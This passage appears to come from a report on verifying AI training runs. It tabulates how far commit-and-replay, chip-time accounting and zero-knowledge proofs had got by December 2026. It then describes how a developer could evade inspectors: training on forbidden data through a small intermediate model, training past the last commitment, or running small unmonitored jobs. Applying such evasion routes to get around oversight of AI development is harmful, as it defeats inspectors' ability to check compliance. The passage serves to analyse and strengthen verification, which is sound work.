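No leading developer is known to have let inspectors check a full training run by any of these methods. The table gives the furthest that each had got by December 2026:

| Method | Stage | Largest known test |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and replay | Working research software | Models with up to 2 billion weights |
| Two computers in a sealed area | Design | None |
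| Accounting for chip time across a data centre | Design, with early work on sensors | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a fine-tuning step | Working prototype | 13 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training a large language model from scratch | Design, with some costs measured | None |

Even a complete system would not detect every violation. A developer could train a small model on forbidden data and then train a larger model on its output. The larger model's records would be accurate and might contain none of the forbidden text. Inspectors could require the same records for any model that generates training data, but a small model needs few chips and could be trained somewhere they don't monitor.

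The developer could also continue training after its last commitment. The weights would then no longer match the final checkpoint, but inspectors would notice only if they could prove which weights customers were using. Because developers often make honest updates to a model after release, each update would need its own short record, linked to the one before.

Small violations are the hardest to detect by any method. The replays will probably miss a change to one segment, and a run on a few hundred chips may fall within the margin of error in the chip accounts. Such a run would also involve few employees, so whistleblowers and interviews are less likely to expose it.
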